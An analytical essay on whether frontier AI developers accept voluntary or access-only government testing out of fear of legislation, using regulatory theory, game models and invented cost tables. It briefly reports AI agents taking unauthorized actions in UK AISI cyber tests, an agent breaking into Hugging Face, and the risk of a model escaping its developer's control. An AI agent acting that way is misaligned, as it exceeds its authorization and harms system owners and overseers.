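# The credibility of legislative threats behind voluntary and access-only frontier AI testing

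## What government testing asks of developers and what a threat of law adds

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Before releasing a new model, they often give it to government specialists, who check whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. No national law in the United States or Britain requires the companies to take part, and the testers cannot block a model's release. One explanation for why companies still take part is that they fear what legislators would do if they stopped. A legislative threat is a stated or implied warning that legislators will pass a law a company dislikes unless it changes its conduct. It is far from obvious that developers believe such threats, or that this belief explains their participation.

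### Who does the testing

In the United States, frontier models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The executive branch set it up without formal authorization from Congress, which a House draft bill of June 2026 would have provided, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI's access to models therefore depends on agreements with the companies. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI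 National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated and continued, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023. It is well funded, and the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but it has no legal right of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute depends on the labs' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They also describe how easily access can be interrupted. In September 2026 the White House asked American labs to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies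 had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, during which British ministers had no statute to invoke. Such a statute seemed close in the institute's early days, when the MLex headline *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* continued with the words "ahead of statutory powers", but the institute still does not have those powers.

### Three arrangements that share a name

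People say "government testing" of three arrangements that put very different demands on a company.

Under voluntary testing, a developer may decline to take part. CAISI, UK AISI and the framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 all work this way.

Under mandatory access without blocking authority, a developer must let testers examine its model but may release it whatever they find. A White House plan that surfaced in May 2026 was close to this. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, described a government review that would not necessarily keep any model off the market, and objected that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. The objection is fair but understates what access alone can do. Officials who have seen a model can warn power grid operators, publish their findings, or take evidence to a legislature.

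Mandatory testing with blocking authority adds the legal power to delay, restrict or forbid a release. One example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release, and the agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

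Blocking authority can also be very narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. Before using the bill's blocking authority, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. With authority this limited, a company could sincerely support Anthropic's bill and still fear Gottheimer's.

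Access-only testing is any arrangement in which government may examine a model but cannot stop its release, whether developers agree to the access or the law requires it. The British debate distinguishes between these powers more carefully than the American one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, asked for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) lists these as separate powers. A legislature could grant the power to compel access without granting the other two.

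### What a developer hands over, and what it risks

Besides early access, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. With its safeguards intact, a model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens would also refuse the tester, who would then learn little about what the model knows or what a user who got round the refusals could extract. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, records that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported such voluntary work with the two institutes in October 2025, and that developers had provided "deep system access". Gottheimer's bill would entitle the NSA to information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

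The most obvious drawback of testing for developers is delay, since a rival may launch first during a month of review. Secrecy is another concern, because a thief or a foreign intelligence service might reach a model through any outsider with access to it, especially access to a version without safeguards. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined "exploitation pathways" in a study of secure outside access (RUSI, 2026).

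A company that volunteers for testing may also supply evidence for a law that would bind it. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorized actions. It found no resulting real-world harm, but the findings reached the press, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* tied them directly to the debate over whether Britain should make testing compulsory.

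The precedent set by voluntary testing works more slowly. Once every leading developer gives the government a few weeks with each model, a legislator who proposes to require that access can say that the industry already manages it. The June executive order envisions voluntary access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and Gottheimer's mandatory review would also start at 30 days. Whether or not his drafters took the number from the order, a company would find it awkward to call that period unworkable.

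But testing also gives developers some benefits that don't depend on the threat of legislation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This is skilled security work, and some of the knowledge it draws on, such as knowledge of weapons, is held mostly by governments. An observer can therefore infer little about a company's motive from its cooperation alone.

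### The enforcement pyramid, and an institute at the bottom of it

The best-known account of how soft and hard regulation fit together comes from Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. Under responsive regulation, which they set out in 1992, a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only if persuasion fails. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base and, above it, warning letters, civil fines, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. Once the firm complies, the regulator moves back down the pyramid. This is the tit-for-tat strategy of game theory, in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the cheating stops.

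The upper levels influence firms mostly without being used. Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can rely on persuasion when they hold severe sanctions, provided they also have milder ones. A regulator whose only sanction is ruinous will rarely dare to use it, and firms know that. Part of the support for the theory came from a classification of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. This pattern fits the theory, but the data could not measure whether those agencies got better results.

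In his fieldwork, however, Braithwaite also watched nursing home managers agree to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never took anyone to court. When asked why, the managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about the residents. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that most firms have mixed motives and that a regulator who treats them all as cheats will alienate those willing to cooperate. Cooperation on AI testing could therefore continue for some time with no threat behind it.

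CAISI and UK AISI are at the base of the pyramid. If a developer declines a test, neither institute can fine it or delay its model. Only Congress or Parliament can take the next step, and no institute director can promise what they will do, because legislatures have their own schedules and disputes. Braithwaite later wrote of a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a weak regulator enlists other bodies with more power. This largely describes the two institutes, except that the ally they would need most is a legislature.

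Legislation is also poorly suited to tit-for-tat. A regulator can punish the one firm that cheats, but a statute on frontier models would bind every frontier developer, including those that had given testers access for years, and it would not lapse when the holdout began to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite partly recognized this problem and proposed another pyramid for whole industries, which runs from self-regulation up to direct commands with automatic punishment. They noted that firms sometimes press a straggler to comply because the political backlash would fall on everyone. It is doubtful that five or six fierce competitors would press one another this way.

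Some British legislators want to add the missing levels of enforcement. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a deployment and suspend a service. UK AISI would keep its technical role and supply evidence. If a developer refused to cooperate, an official with defined powers would respond, and developers would not have to guess whether Parliament would act.

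### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the influence that a state's power to legislate has on nominally voluntary arrangements. "Hierarchy" here means decisions that a legislature or an executive can impose. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, asked whether rule-making by industries and specialist bodies works by itself or needs this power in the background. Their use of the term can cover inducements as well as threats. They say a firm's response to a threat depends on how likely legislators are to carry it out and on how they would do so. How they would do so matters for AI because Anthropic's bill and Gottheimer's differ so much.

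Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, tested this idea on environmental self-regulation in the European paper and PVC industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that even carrying out the commitments required at least a weak threat of government intervention, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

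Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, would count as a threat almost anything an official with regulatory power says or does to signal a desired change of conduct, even if the official never mentions a penalty. This definition reasonably covers a minister who "has not ruled out" a law, but it is so broad that it explains little about why a company agreed to one test and refused another. He more usefully observes that hearings, inquiries and draft bills reveal more commitment than talk does. He also warns that officials apply much of the pressure in private. A thin public record of threats is therefore weak evidence that nobody made any.

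### How likely a law is, and whether refusing makes it likelier

Four sets of legislators could threaten frontier developers with regulation. In Congress, Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring argues in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that this division leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US states may move faster, although Congress could displace their laws with its own (preemption). The European Union has already passed a binding law, the AI Act. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek.

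For each of these places, a developer has to judge both how likely a law is and whether refusing a test would make one more likely. The developer faces a conditional threat, meaning one whose execution depends on how the firm responds, only if refusing would make a law more likely. The odds of a law alone therefore don't measure the strength of the threat.

The threat of a law gives a developer a reason to cooperate only if refusing makes the law more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer puts the chance of a strict testing law at 70 percent whether or not it lets CAISI examine its next model. The law is probable, but fear of it gives the developer no reason to agree. Now suppose the developer puts the chance at 10 percent if it cooperates and 25 percent if it refuses. The law is unlikely in both cases, but refusing raises the chance by 15 percentage points, and a company might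 well accept a month's delay to avoid that.

Recent bills in Congress look more like the 70 percent case, in that refusals did not prompt them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) traces the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, to a security breach. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gottheimer introduced his bill even though CAISI had announced six months earlier that five leading developers were cooperating, and he argued that voluntary testing could not provide national security oversight. These are only two bills, and neither shows what Congress would do if a major developer publicly refused testing. Such a refusal would make news and could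 prompt action from members who have so far been content with the agreements.

Cooperation could even raise the chance of a law, if tests produce alarming findings or make compulsory review look easy. A developer that thinks a law is coming regardless may still cooperate, in the hope that legislators will listen to it when they write the text. An outsider would see the same signed agreement and the same model given to testers whether the developer was trying to prevent a law or to influence its content.

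## When a threat of legislation changes what a firm does

A legislator who threatens a firm with a law also makes a promise, because she implies that she will leave the firm alone if it changes its conduct. Guy Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) models this exchange as a noncooperative game, in which each player pursues its own interests and no court enforces a deal. The legislator makes her demand, the firm complies or refuses, and she then decides whether to legislate. The firm therefore has to predict whether she will legislate if it complies, as well as if it refuses.

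The threat changes the firm's conduct only if the firm believes that the legislator means it (the credibility condition) and that the law is likely enough to pass (the effectiveness condition). A junior member who is sincere but lacks the votes gives the firm little reason to change, as does a party leader who has the votes but may be bluffing. Halfteck traces credibility to legislators' earlier commitments, reputation and emotions. A member who campaigned on AI safety, for example, would find it embarrassing to drop a testing bill.

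Halfteck also observed that a legislator without a majority can use a threat to change policy. He objected to this on democratic grounds because it bypasses other legislators, the president's veto and the courts. But such a threat works only while firms overestimate her chances of passing the law, or fear the law so much that even a small chance worries them.

A threat is also hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models a regulator who threatens to make two firms disclose everything about their prospects to investors. The firms believe the threat only if the rule would bring investors more than it costs to introduce and enforce. Sponsors of a bill in Congress also use up floor time and favors that they could use for something else, though they don't calculate costs and benefits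 this way.

### What the firm compares

These conditions are easier to apply when expressed in money. Let c be the cost of voluntary testing to a developer, including delay, staff time and risk to its secrets, minus whatever it gains from the tests. Let L be the cost of the threatened law to the developer. Let pR be the chance that the law passes if the developer refuses testing, and pC the chance if it cooperates.

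A developer that cooperates pays c and still faces the law with probability pC, so it expects to lose c + pC × L. A developer that refuses expects to lose pR × L. Cooperating is cheaper if

c < (pR − pC) × L.

The figures in this table are invented, and in every row voluntary testing costs the developer $30 million.

| Chance of a law after refusal (pR) | Chance after cooperation (pC) | Cost of the law (L) | Expected saving, (pR − pC) × L | What the developer does |
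|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $400m | $80m | Cooperates |
| 10% | 5% | $400m | $20m | Refuses |
| 90% | 85% | $400m | $20m | Refuses |

With these costs, the developer has a reason to accept testing only if refusing would raise the law's chance of passing by more than 7.5 percentage points, whether that chance starts at 10 percent or 90 percent.

The probabilities are the developer's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A cautious board might pay $30 million to avoid a smaller expected loss, as people do when they insure a house. If the vulnerabilities that testers find are worth more to the developer than the testing costs it, c is negative and the developer has reason to agree to testing without a threat.

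A small change in the odds of legislation can change what a firm does if the law would do it very great harm. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, gives the example of someone who holds a gun to your head and demands a change to a contract. Even if you know the chance that she will fire is only 1 percent, you will probably sign. If testing costs a developer $30 million, a shift of one percentage point would justify it only if the law would cost the developer more than $3 billion. A law that kept a flagship model off the market for months might cost that much, but one that required a month of access for testers probably would not.

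### Threats, and warnings of what would happen anyway

Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, wanted to explain why courts sometimes void agreements made under a threat of lawful action. He calls a threat contrived if the person making it would not have taken the action had she been unable to make threats. If she would have taken it anyway, she is giving an uncontrived warning. In one of his examples, a foundry has agreed to supply castings at 50 cents each, but the price of metal rises and rival foundries now charge 55 cents. If the foundry would stop delivering at the old price, its request for 55 cents may be a warning. A demand for 75 cents looks contrived, because the foundry would have gone on delivering for much less.

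The same test distinguishes a legislator's warning from a contrived threat. A senator who thinks untested models are dangerous would press for a testing law even if nobody had proposed voluntary agreements, so she is warning developers when she tells them about her bill. A senator who has no interest in such a law, and mentions one only to get a company to sign a voluntary agreement, is making a contrived threat. Developers should find the first senator easier to believe because she already has a reason to pursue her bill.

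In this test, "anyway" means "without a threat", not "whatever the developers do". The worried senator might drop her bill if the companies let the government test their models, because she would no longer have a reason for it. Refusing would then make a statute much more likely, so her warning gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. But if she wants a statute however they behave, pR and pC are the same, and her warning only helps them prepare for it.

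A contrived threat can be credible, because the threatener may carry it out to avoid losing face or weakening her next threat. She can also carry it out in stages. Elhauge describes a supplier who withholds deliveries one day at a time. Withholding them brings the supplier no profit in itself, but each further day harms the buyer, so the supplier can expect him to give in. Legislators can likewise hold a hearing, then publish a draft, then schedule a committee vote, and a developer can settle at any point. The comparison is loose, since a day without parts may shut a factory, while a day of hearings mostly just embarrasses executives. Still, each stage takes little effort from the legislator and slightly raises the odds of a law.

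Some legislators may commit themselves in public so that they cannot easily retreat. The economist Thomas Schelling would have called what they then tell the firm a warning, because by that point they have their own reasons to act. Elhauge would still call it a contrived threat, because they made the commitment only in order to threaten. His distinction matters to a court deciding whether to enforce the resulting agreement, but a developer deciding whether to hand over a model cares only about what the legislators will do next.

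### What a stronger threat buys

The analysis so far has given the developer only two choices, but testing comes in degrees. A company can give testers three days or thirty, and it can include or withhold a version of the model without safeguards. Environmental economists have studied similar bargains, in which a polluter offers to cut emissions by some amount to avoid a law.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator bargaining with a single firm under the threat of a law. Some agreement always exists that leaves both sides better off, and the firm generally promises to cut more pollution if the law is more likely. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), a firm that has done nothing beforehand accepts any agreement that costs it no more than p × C, where p is the chance of a law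 if talks fail and C is the cost of obeying that law. This is the rule above with pC, the chance of a law if the firm cooperates, set to zero, because an agreement in their model ends the threat. With the invented figures, the developer would bear testing costs of up to $100 million if cooperation ruled out the law, and up to $80 million if a 5 percent chance remained.

The two sides can always find a deal in this model because the law is a gamble for both of them. Without a deal, the firm will face either a heavy burden or none. It prefers a certain, moderate burden because each further unit of pollution costs more to remove than the last. The regulator also prefers a moderate improvement now to a large one that may never come, and a deal saves her the effort of getting a bill passed.

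A weak threat may therefore produce limited cooperation in AI testing, which an outsider who sees only a signed agreement could easily mistake for full cooperation. Similarly, when investments were risky in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, firms disclosed just enough to make the rule not worth imposing. When investments were safer, one firm sometimes disclosed everything because doing so also helped it attract money. A developer that hopes to win government customers through testing might likewise cooperate more than the threat requires.

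These models also offer a reason for pC to be lower than pR. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli took the chance of a law as given. Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator raise it by lobbying legislators, for example by gathering evidence that the law is needed. The regulator works harder the more the law would improve on what firms already do, and so does less to get it passed if a firm has cleaned up its own conduct. That firm can also get a lighter agreement if talks follow, which is why Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that good conduct before negotiations may leave the public worse off. They get a different result if the regulator can influence only how strict the law is, not how likely it is to pass.

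### When the threatened law only grants access

Suppose that Congress threatens only a law that would make access compulsory but leave developers free to release whatever they like. Such a law might cost the developer $60 million (another invented figure) instead of $400 million. If the chance of the law passing is 25 percent after refusal and 5 percent after cooperation, cooperating saves an expected $12 million but still costs $30 million, so the developer refuses. It would cooperate only if refusal raised the chance of the law by more than 50 percentage points.

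A developer motivated only by fear of a law would not volunteer for tests if the law would be no more burdensome than the tests, however likely the law was. Volunteering can lower the probability of the law by at most 100 percentage points, so the developer would be accepting a certain burden to avoid a possible one that is no larger. Fear of compulsory access therefore can't by itself explain why a company volunteers the same access on equally burdensome terms. The company must be getting something else from the tests, or it must fear a harsher law.

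If legislators lose interest in a bill once firms already do most of what it would require, voluntary testing should weaken the case for compulsory access. It does much less to weaken the case for the harsher law, which grants blocking authority, because a developer that lets CAISI examine a model has not agreed to hold the model back. Suppose that cooperation lowers the chance of a $400 million blocking law only from 25 to 20 percent. The expected saving is then $20 million, which is again too little for the developer to cooperate. Cooperation may therefore do more to prevent compulsory access, which developers mind less, than to prevent a blocking law. A long run of reassuring test results could persuade legislators that blocking authority is unnecessary, but alarming results would strengthen the case for it.

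### Lobbying as a third option

A developer can also lobby against a bill. Suppose it refuses testing and spends $20 million on lobbying, which keeps the chance of the $400 million law at 5 percent. Its expected cost is the $20 million for lobbying plus $20 million for the remaining risk, or $40 million. Cooperating costs $30 million plus the same $20 million of risk, or $50 million, and refusing without lobbying costs $100 million. The threat in this example is strong enough to make cooperation better than inaction, but the developer still refuses because lobbying is cheaper. Doing both would not help, since cooperation and lobbying together would cost $50 million even if they removed the risk entirely.

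The developer's choice depends largely on how much lobbying reduces the chance of a law. If the same $20 million left that chance at 10 percent, the total would be $60 million and the developer would prefer testing. The two options would cost the same at 7.5 percent. What AI companies actually spend on lobbying is a separate question, and a company that already employs lobbyists for other purposes may be able to fight one more bill for little extra money.

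*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models a contest in which a green lobby and a polluters' lobby try to influence the legislature, and their efforts determine the chance of a law. Fleckinger and Glachant model a similar contest between a regulator and a firm, where the chance of a law equals the regulator's share of their combined spending. Cooperation is still worthwhile in their model, because the regulator has less to gain from a law if the firm has already improved its conduct.

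The prospect of lobbying can also make cooperation more attractive. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, counts the money that a polluter would spend on softening a law as part of what the law would cost it. If both sides keep their word, the polluter in his model will accept a voluntary target stricter than the law, because the agreement spares it the expense of lobbying. A developer that expects a long campaign against a testing bill should therefore add the cost of the campaign to L. Lobbying weakens the threat when it is cheap and effective, but when it is expensive and a law may pass anyway, having to lobby becomes another reason to agree to tests.

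### One developer among several

The figures so far apply to a developer whose choice alone determines whether legislators are satisfied. There are at least five frontier developers, and a law would bind all of them. Suppose the chance of a law is 5 percent if all five cooperate and rises by 4 percentage points with each refusal, to 25 percent if all five refuse. A developer that refuses then raises its own expected loss from a law by $16 million but saves the $30 million cost of testing, so each does better to refuse, whatever the others do. If all five refuse, each expects to lose $100 million, compared with $50 million, including testing, if all five cooperate.

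This is the free-rider problem, in which every firm gains from avoiding the law but only those that cooperate pay for it. Segerson and Miceli found that it can make a voluntary agreement less likely when a threat covers several firms. It does not always prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that together emit 20 units of pollution. The regulator will impose a tax of $4 a unit unless they cut the total to 16. If both take part, they share the cut, and if only one does, it makes the whole cut. The table gives the profits of firm 1 and then firm 2, in dollars.

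| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 earns more by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 earns more by making the whole cut itself ($84) than by facing the tax ($64). In either stable outcome, one firm makes the whole cut and the other benefits, so the threat works even though only half the industry takes part. A stricter target makes this outcome less secure. If the regulator wants the total down to 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by acting and both firms may stay out.

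Suijs and Wielhouwer reach a similar result for disclosure, where one informative firm can be enough to prevent regulation. They suggest that an authority may need only some firms to sign up, preferably the market leaders. But each firm may wait for the other to go first, and the regulator may lose patience with both.

Whether this pattern carries over to AI depends on how much cooperation legislators would consider enough. Pollution adds up, so one firm's extra cut can replace another's, but testing Anthropic's model reveals little about xAI's. Legislators might therefore decide that the voluntary system had failed as soon as one leading developer left it. If the other four were still cooperating, the fifth developer's refusal would raise the chance of a law by the full 20 points, so it would have good reason to stay. If another company had already refused, a further refusal would not raise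 the chance any more. Cooperation could therefore last for years and then collapse quickly after the first refusal.

Legislators could encourage this all-or-nothing pattern by saying in advance how many companies must take part. Brau and Carraro (2011) found in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that when members gain more from an agreement than outsiders do, the agreement can survive only with a minimum participation rule. Under such a rule, each required member knows that leaving would end the agreement.

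Somebody must also check that members keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) show in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that firms will form fewer agreements if they have to pay for this policing themselves, although the agreements they do form will include more firms. In AI testing, the government's testers would probably be the first to notice that a developer had given them a weaker model or too little time.

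### A promise that the next legislature can ignore

The implied promise that no law is coming is the weakest part of the bargain. A new Congress or Parliament may repeal whatever the last one enacted, and this promise doesn't even have the force of law. The US House of Representatives is elected every two years, and a committee chair who gives developers such an assurance may lose the post if control of the chamber changes.

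In the invented example, a developer that expects a new Congress to legislate despite its cooperation might raise its estimate of pC from 5 to 20 percent. If pR stays at 25 percent, cooperating saves an expected $20 million instead of $80 million. The developer then refuses because it no longer believes that cooperation will be rewarded, even though the threat itself has not changed.

The economic models mostly avoid this problem because a single regulator makes the agreement and also decides when to ask for a law. Fleckinger and Glachant distinguish traditional voluntary agreements, in which the regulator commits not to take further measures, from self-regulation, in which she makes no commitment. By this standard, testing through CAISI has much in common with self-regulation, because CAISI signs the agreements but members of Congress can keep drafting bills during the tests.

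Turnover also weakens the threat, since the legislators who made it may have left office before their bill reaches a vote. A company can take advantage of the delay. Glachant points out that a polluter that cares much more about present costs than future ones may sign an agreement it does not intend to keep, just to put off the law. An AI developer may well have similar priorities, because a new model earns most of its money before a better one replaces it, and a year's delay could cover the whole commercial life of the model the government wanted to test.

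Halfteck proposed replacing the threat with a statute that takes effect after a delay and lapses if firms bring about the result legislators want. Congress might, for example, pass an AI testing law that would start in two years unless every frontier developer had given CAISI adequate access by then. Refusal would make the law almost certain and cooperation would cancel it, so the gap between pR and pC would be close to its maximum. A later Congress could still repeal the statute or pass a stricter one, but it would need the votes. But passing the statute in the first place also takes a majority, and a legislator may be relying on threats because she lacks one.

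## Four views of whether developers believe the threat

Developers keep their estimates of pR and pC private, so outsiders have to infer them from what legislators and the companies have done. Some commentators think the threat is empty, and others think it is real. A third group thinks developers fear the president more than any legislature, and a fourth thinks they want a federal law and fear only a badly designed one or a different one in every state. Most were arguing about what governments should do, and few say outright what developers believe, but each argument implies an answer.

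### An empty threat

The first reason to doubt the threat is Congress's record. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that officials might feel "stymied by the split Congress" and want to look active. If she was right, the pledges were a substitute for a law the White House could not get, and the companies that signed presumably knew that.

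Fourteen months later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that AI companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and he blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis" in particular.

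If no law is coming, a developer risks little by refusing a test. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* similarly argued that companies could break their own safety policies "without serious repercussions". Just Security, a website on national security law, objected to the June 2026 executive order on the same grounds. The labs seem willing to cooperate for now, but the order makes no provision for a lab that later refuses.

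The threat may also weaken with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power and lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI systems. If so, lobbying will become a cheaper alternative to testing.

The companies' recent conduct offers some support for the view that they doubt the threat. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that feared legislation would presumably avoid giving legislators such an easy argument for it. But competition could also explain the retreat, since a lab that relaxes its standards gives its rivals a commercial reason to follow, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential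 Opacity* (2026) points out.

But several of the same companies kept giving their models to government testers. If the threat is empty, they must have done so for the other benefits of testing, such as learning about the vulnerabilities that testers find. That is plausible, but it implies that a company would stop once testing became more trouble than it was worth.

### A real threat

The most obvious reply is that legislators have passed laws. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, noted in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that all three states now make frontier developers publish safety frameworks. The European Union has also passed its AI Act.

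Lawyers had warned companies not to relax after the California veto, and clients who listened had about a year to prepare. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* quoted the governor's statement that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

The most direct claim that developers test to avoid laws comes from a journalist. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with American and British testers, although no rule required it. Campaigners worried that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its public safety commitments. Hersey interpreted the companies' behavior as an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. If a company thought officials cared more about access to models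 than about pledges, this motive would explain why it might neglect its pledges but still take part in tests.

Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues more broadly that once models can threaten national security, governments have to regulate them, and even the most determined opponents of regulation become regulators. Its example is President Trump, who revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and signed his own sixteen months later. Transformer also noted that the industry's main super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited money, had begun to endorse regulation.

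Hersey and Transformer both give developers reason to expect laws, but only Hersey gives them a reason to volunteer for tests. If powerful models will bring regulation whatever companies do, as Transformer suggests, accepting tests would not prevent it. A prudent developer would instead hire compliance staff and lobby over the details.

A developer might cooperate to get a milder law, even if cooperating would not make a law less likely. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warned that if the government has no orderly process when a serious AI-based cyber threat arrives, it will improvise under immense political pressure and probably overreach. A developer that took this warning seriously might help build a testing system now, so that legislators would have an alternative to a ban after an attack. Cooperation would then reduce L, the cost of the law.

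### The president's power

Ball thinks the pressure on developers comes from the executive branch. As soon as Trump signed the June executive order, Ball argued that it amounted to a licensing requirement, although the text expressly rules one out. By the end of the month he considered himself proved right, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market and OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

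Ball argues that this works largely because every week of delay costs developers money. Frontier models are enormously expensive to train, and developers recover much of that expense in the few months before competitors catch up. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that nobody knew what a model had to do to win approval, including the officials who would give it. In the terms used above, L is very large, and the administration can impose it within days and without a vote in Congress.

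Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he said he spoke only for himself. Adam Conner, who has no such tie, reaches much the same conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model and is certain that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic.

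Conner's evidence is that the limited launch came two weeks after the export controls, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" in a post and attributed it to the government's request. This shows a developer publicly doing something it did not want to do, which most arguments about legislative threats cannot show. It doesn't show what OpenAI thought would happen if it refused, and Conner has no statement from OpenAI that fear was its reason. Ball also expected the government to keep refusing broad releases until it had a safety standard, but the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch less than two weeks after he wrote.

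Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing a month before Ball, thought the administration was reluctant even to ask for voluntary tests. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft about three hours beforehand, after a phone call from his former AI adviser David Sacks. They concluded that voluntary testing was the most this administration would accept. Trump signed a revised version within two weeks and imposed the export controls ten days after signing it.

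These reversals make the president's intentions hard to predict. A developer might turn to its own allies, or it might cooperate generously because it cannot tell what will provoke him. Ball recalls that the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable officials after what he calls the raw exercise of state power under Biden, and he sees AI companies moving the same way. If he is right, developers could want a federal statute as protection from the president.

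### The wrong law, or fifty of them

Developers were asking for federal law before the executive order. In submissions to the government in 2025, OpenAI complained of a "patchwork" of proposed rules and offered a voluntary partnership on national security, while Google asked Congress to displace state laws on frontier models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes such requests as pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. On this account, developers let federal officials test their models partly to avoid state laws.

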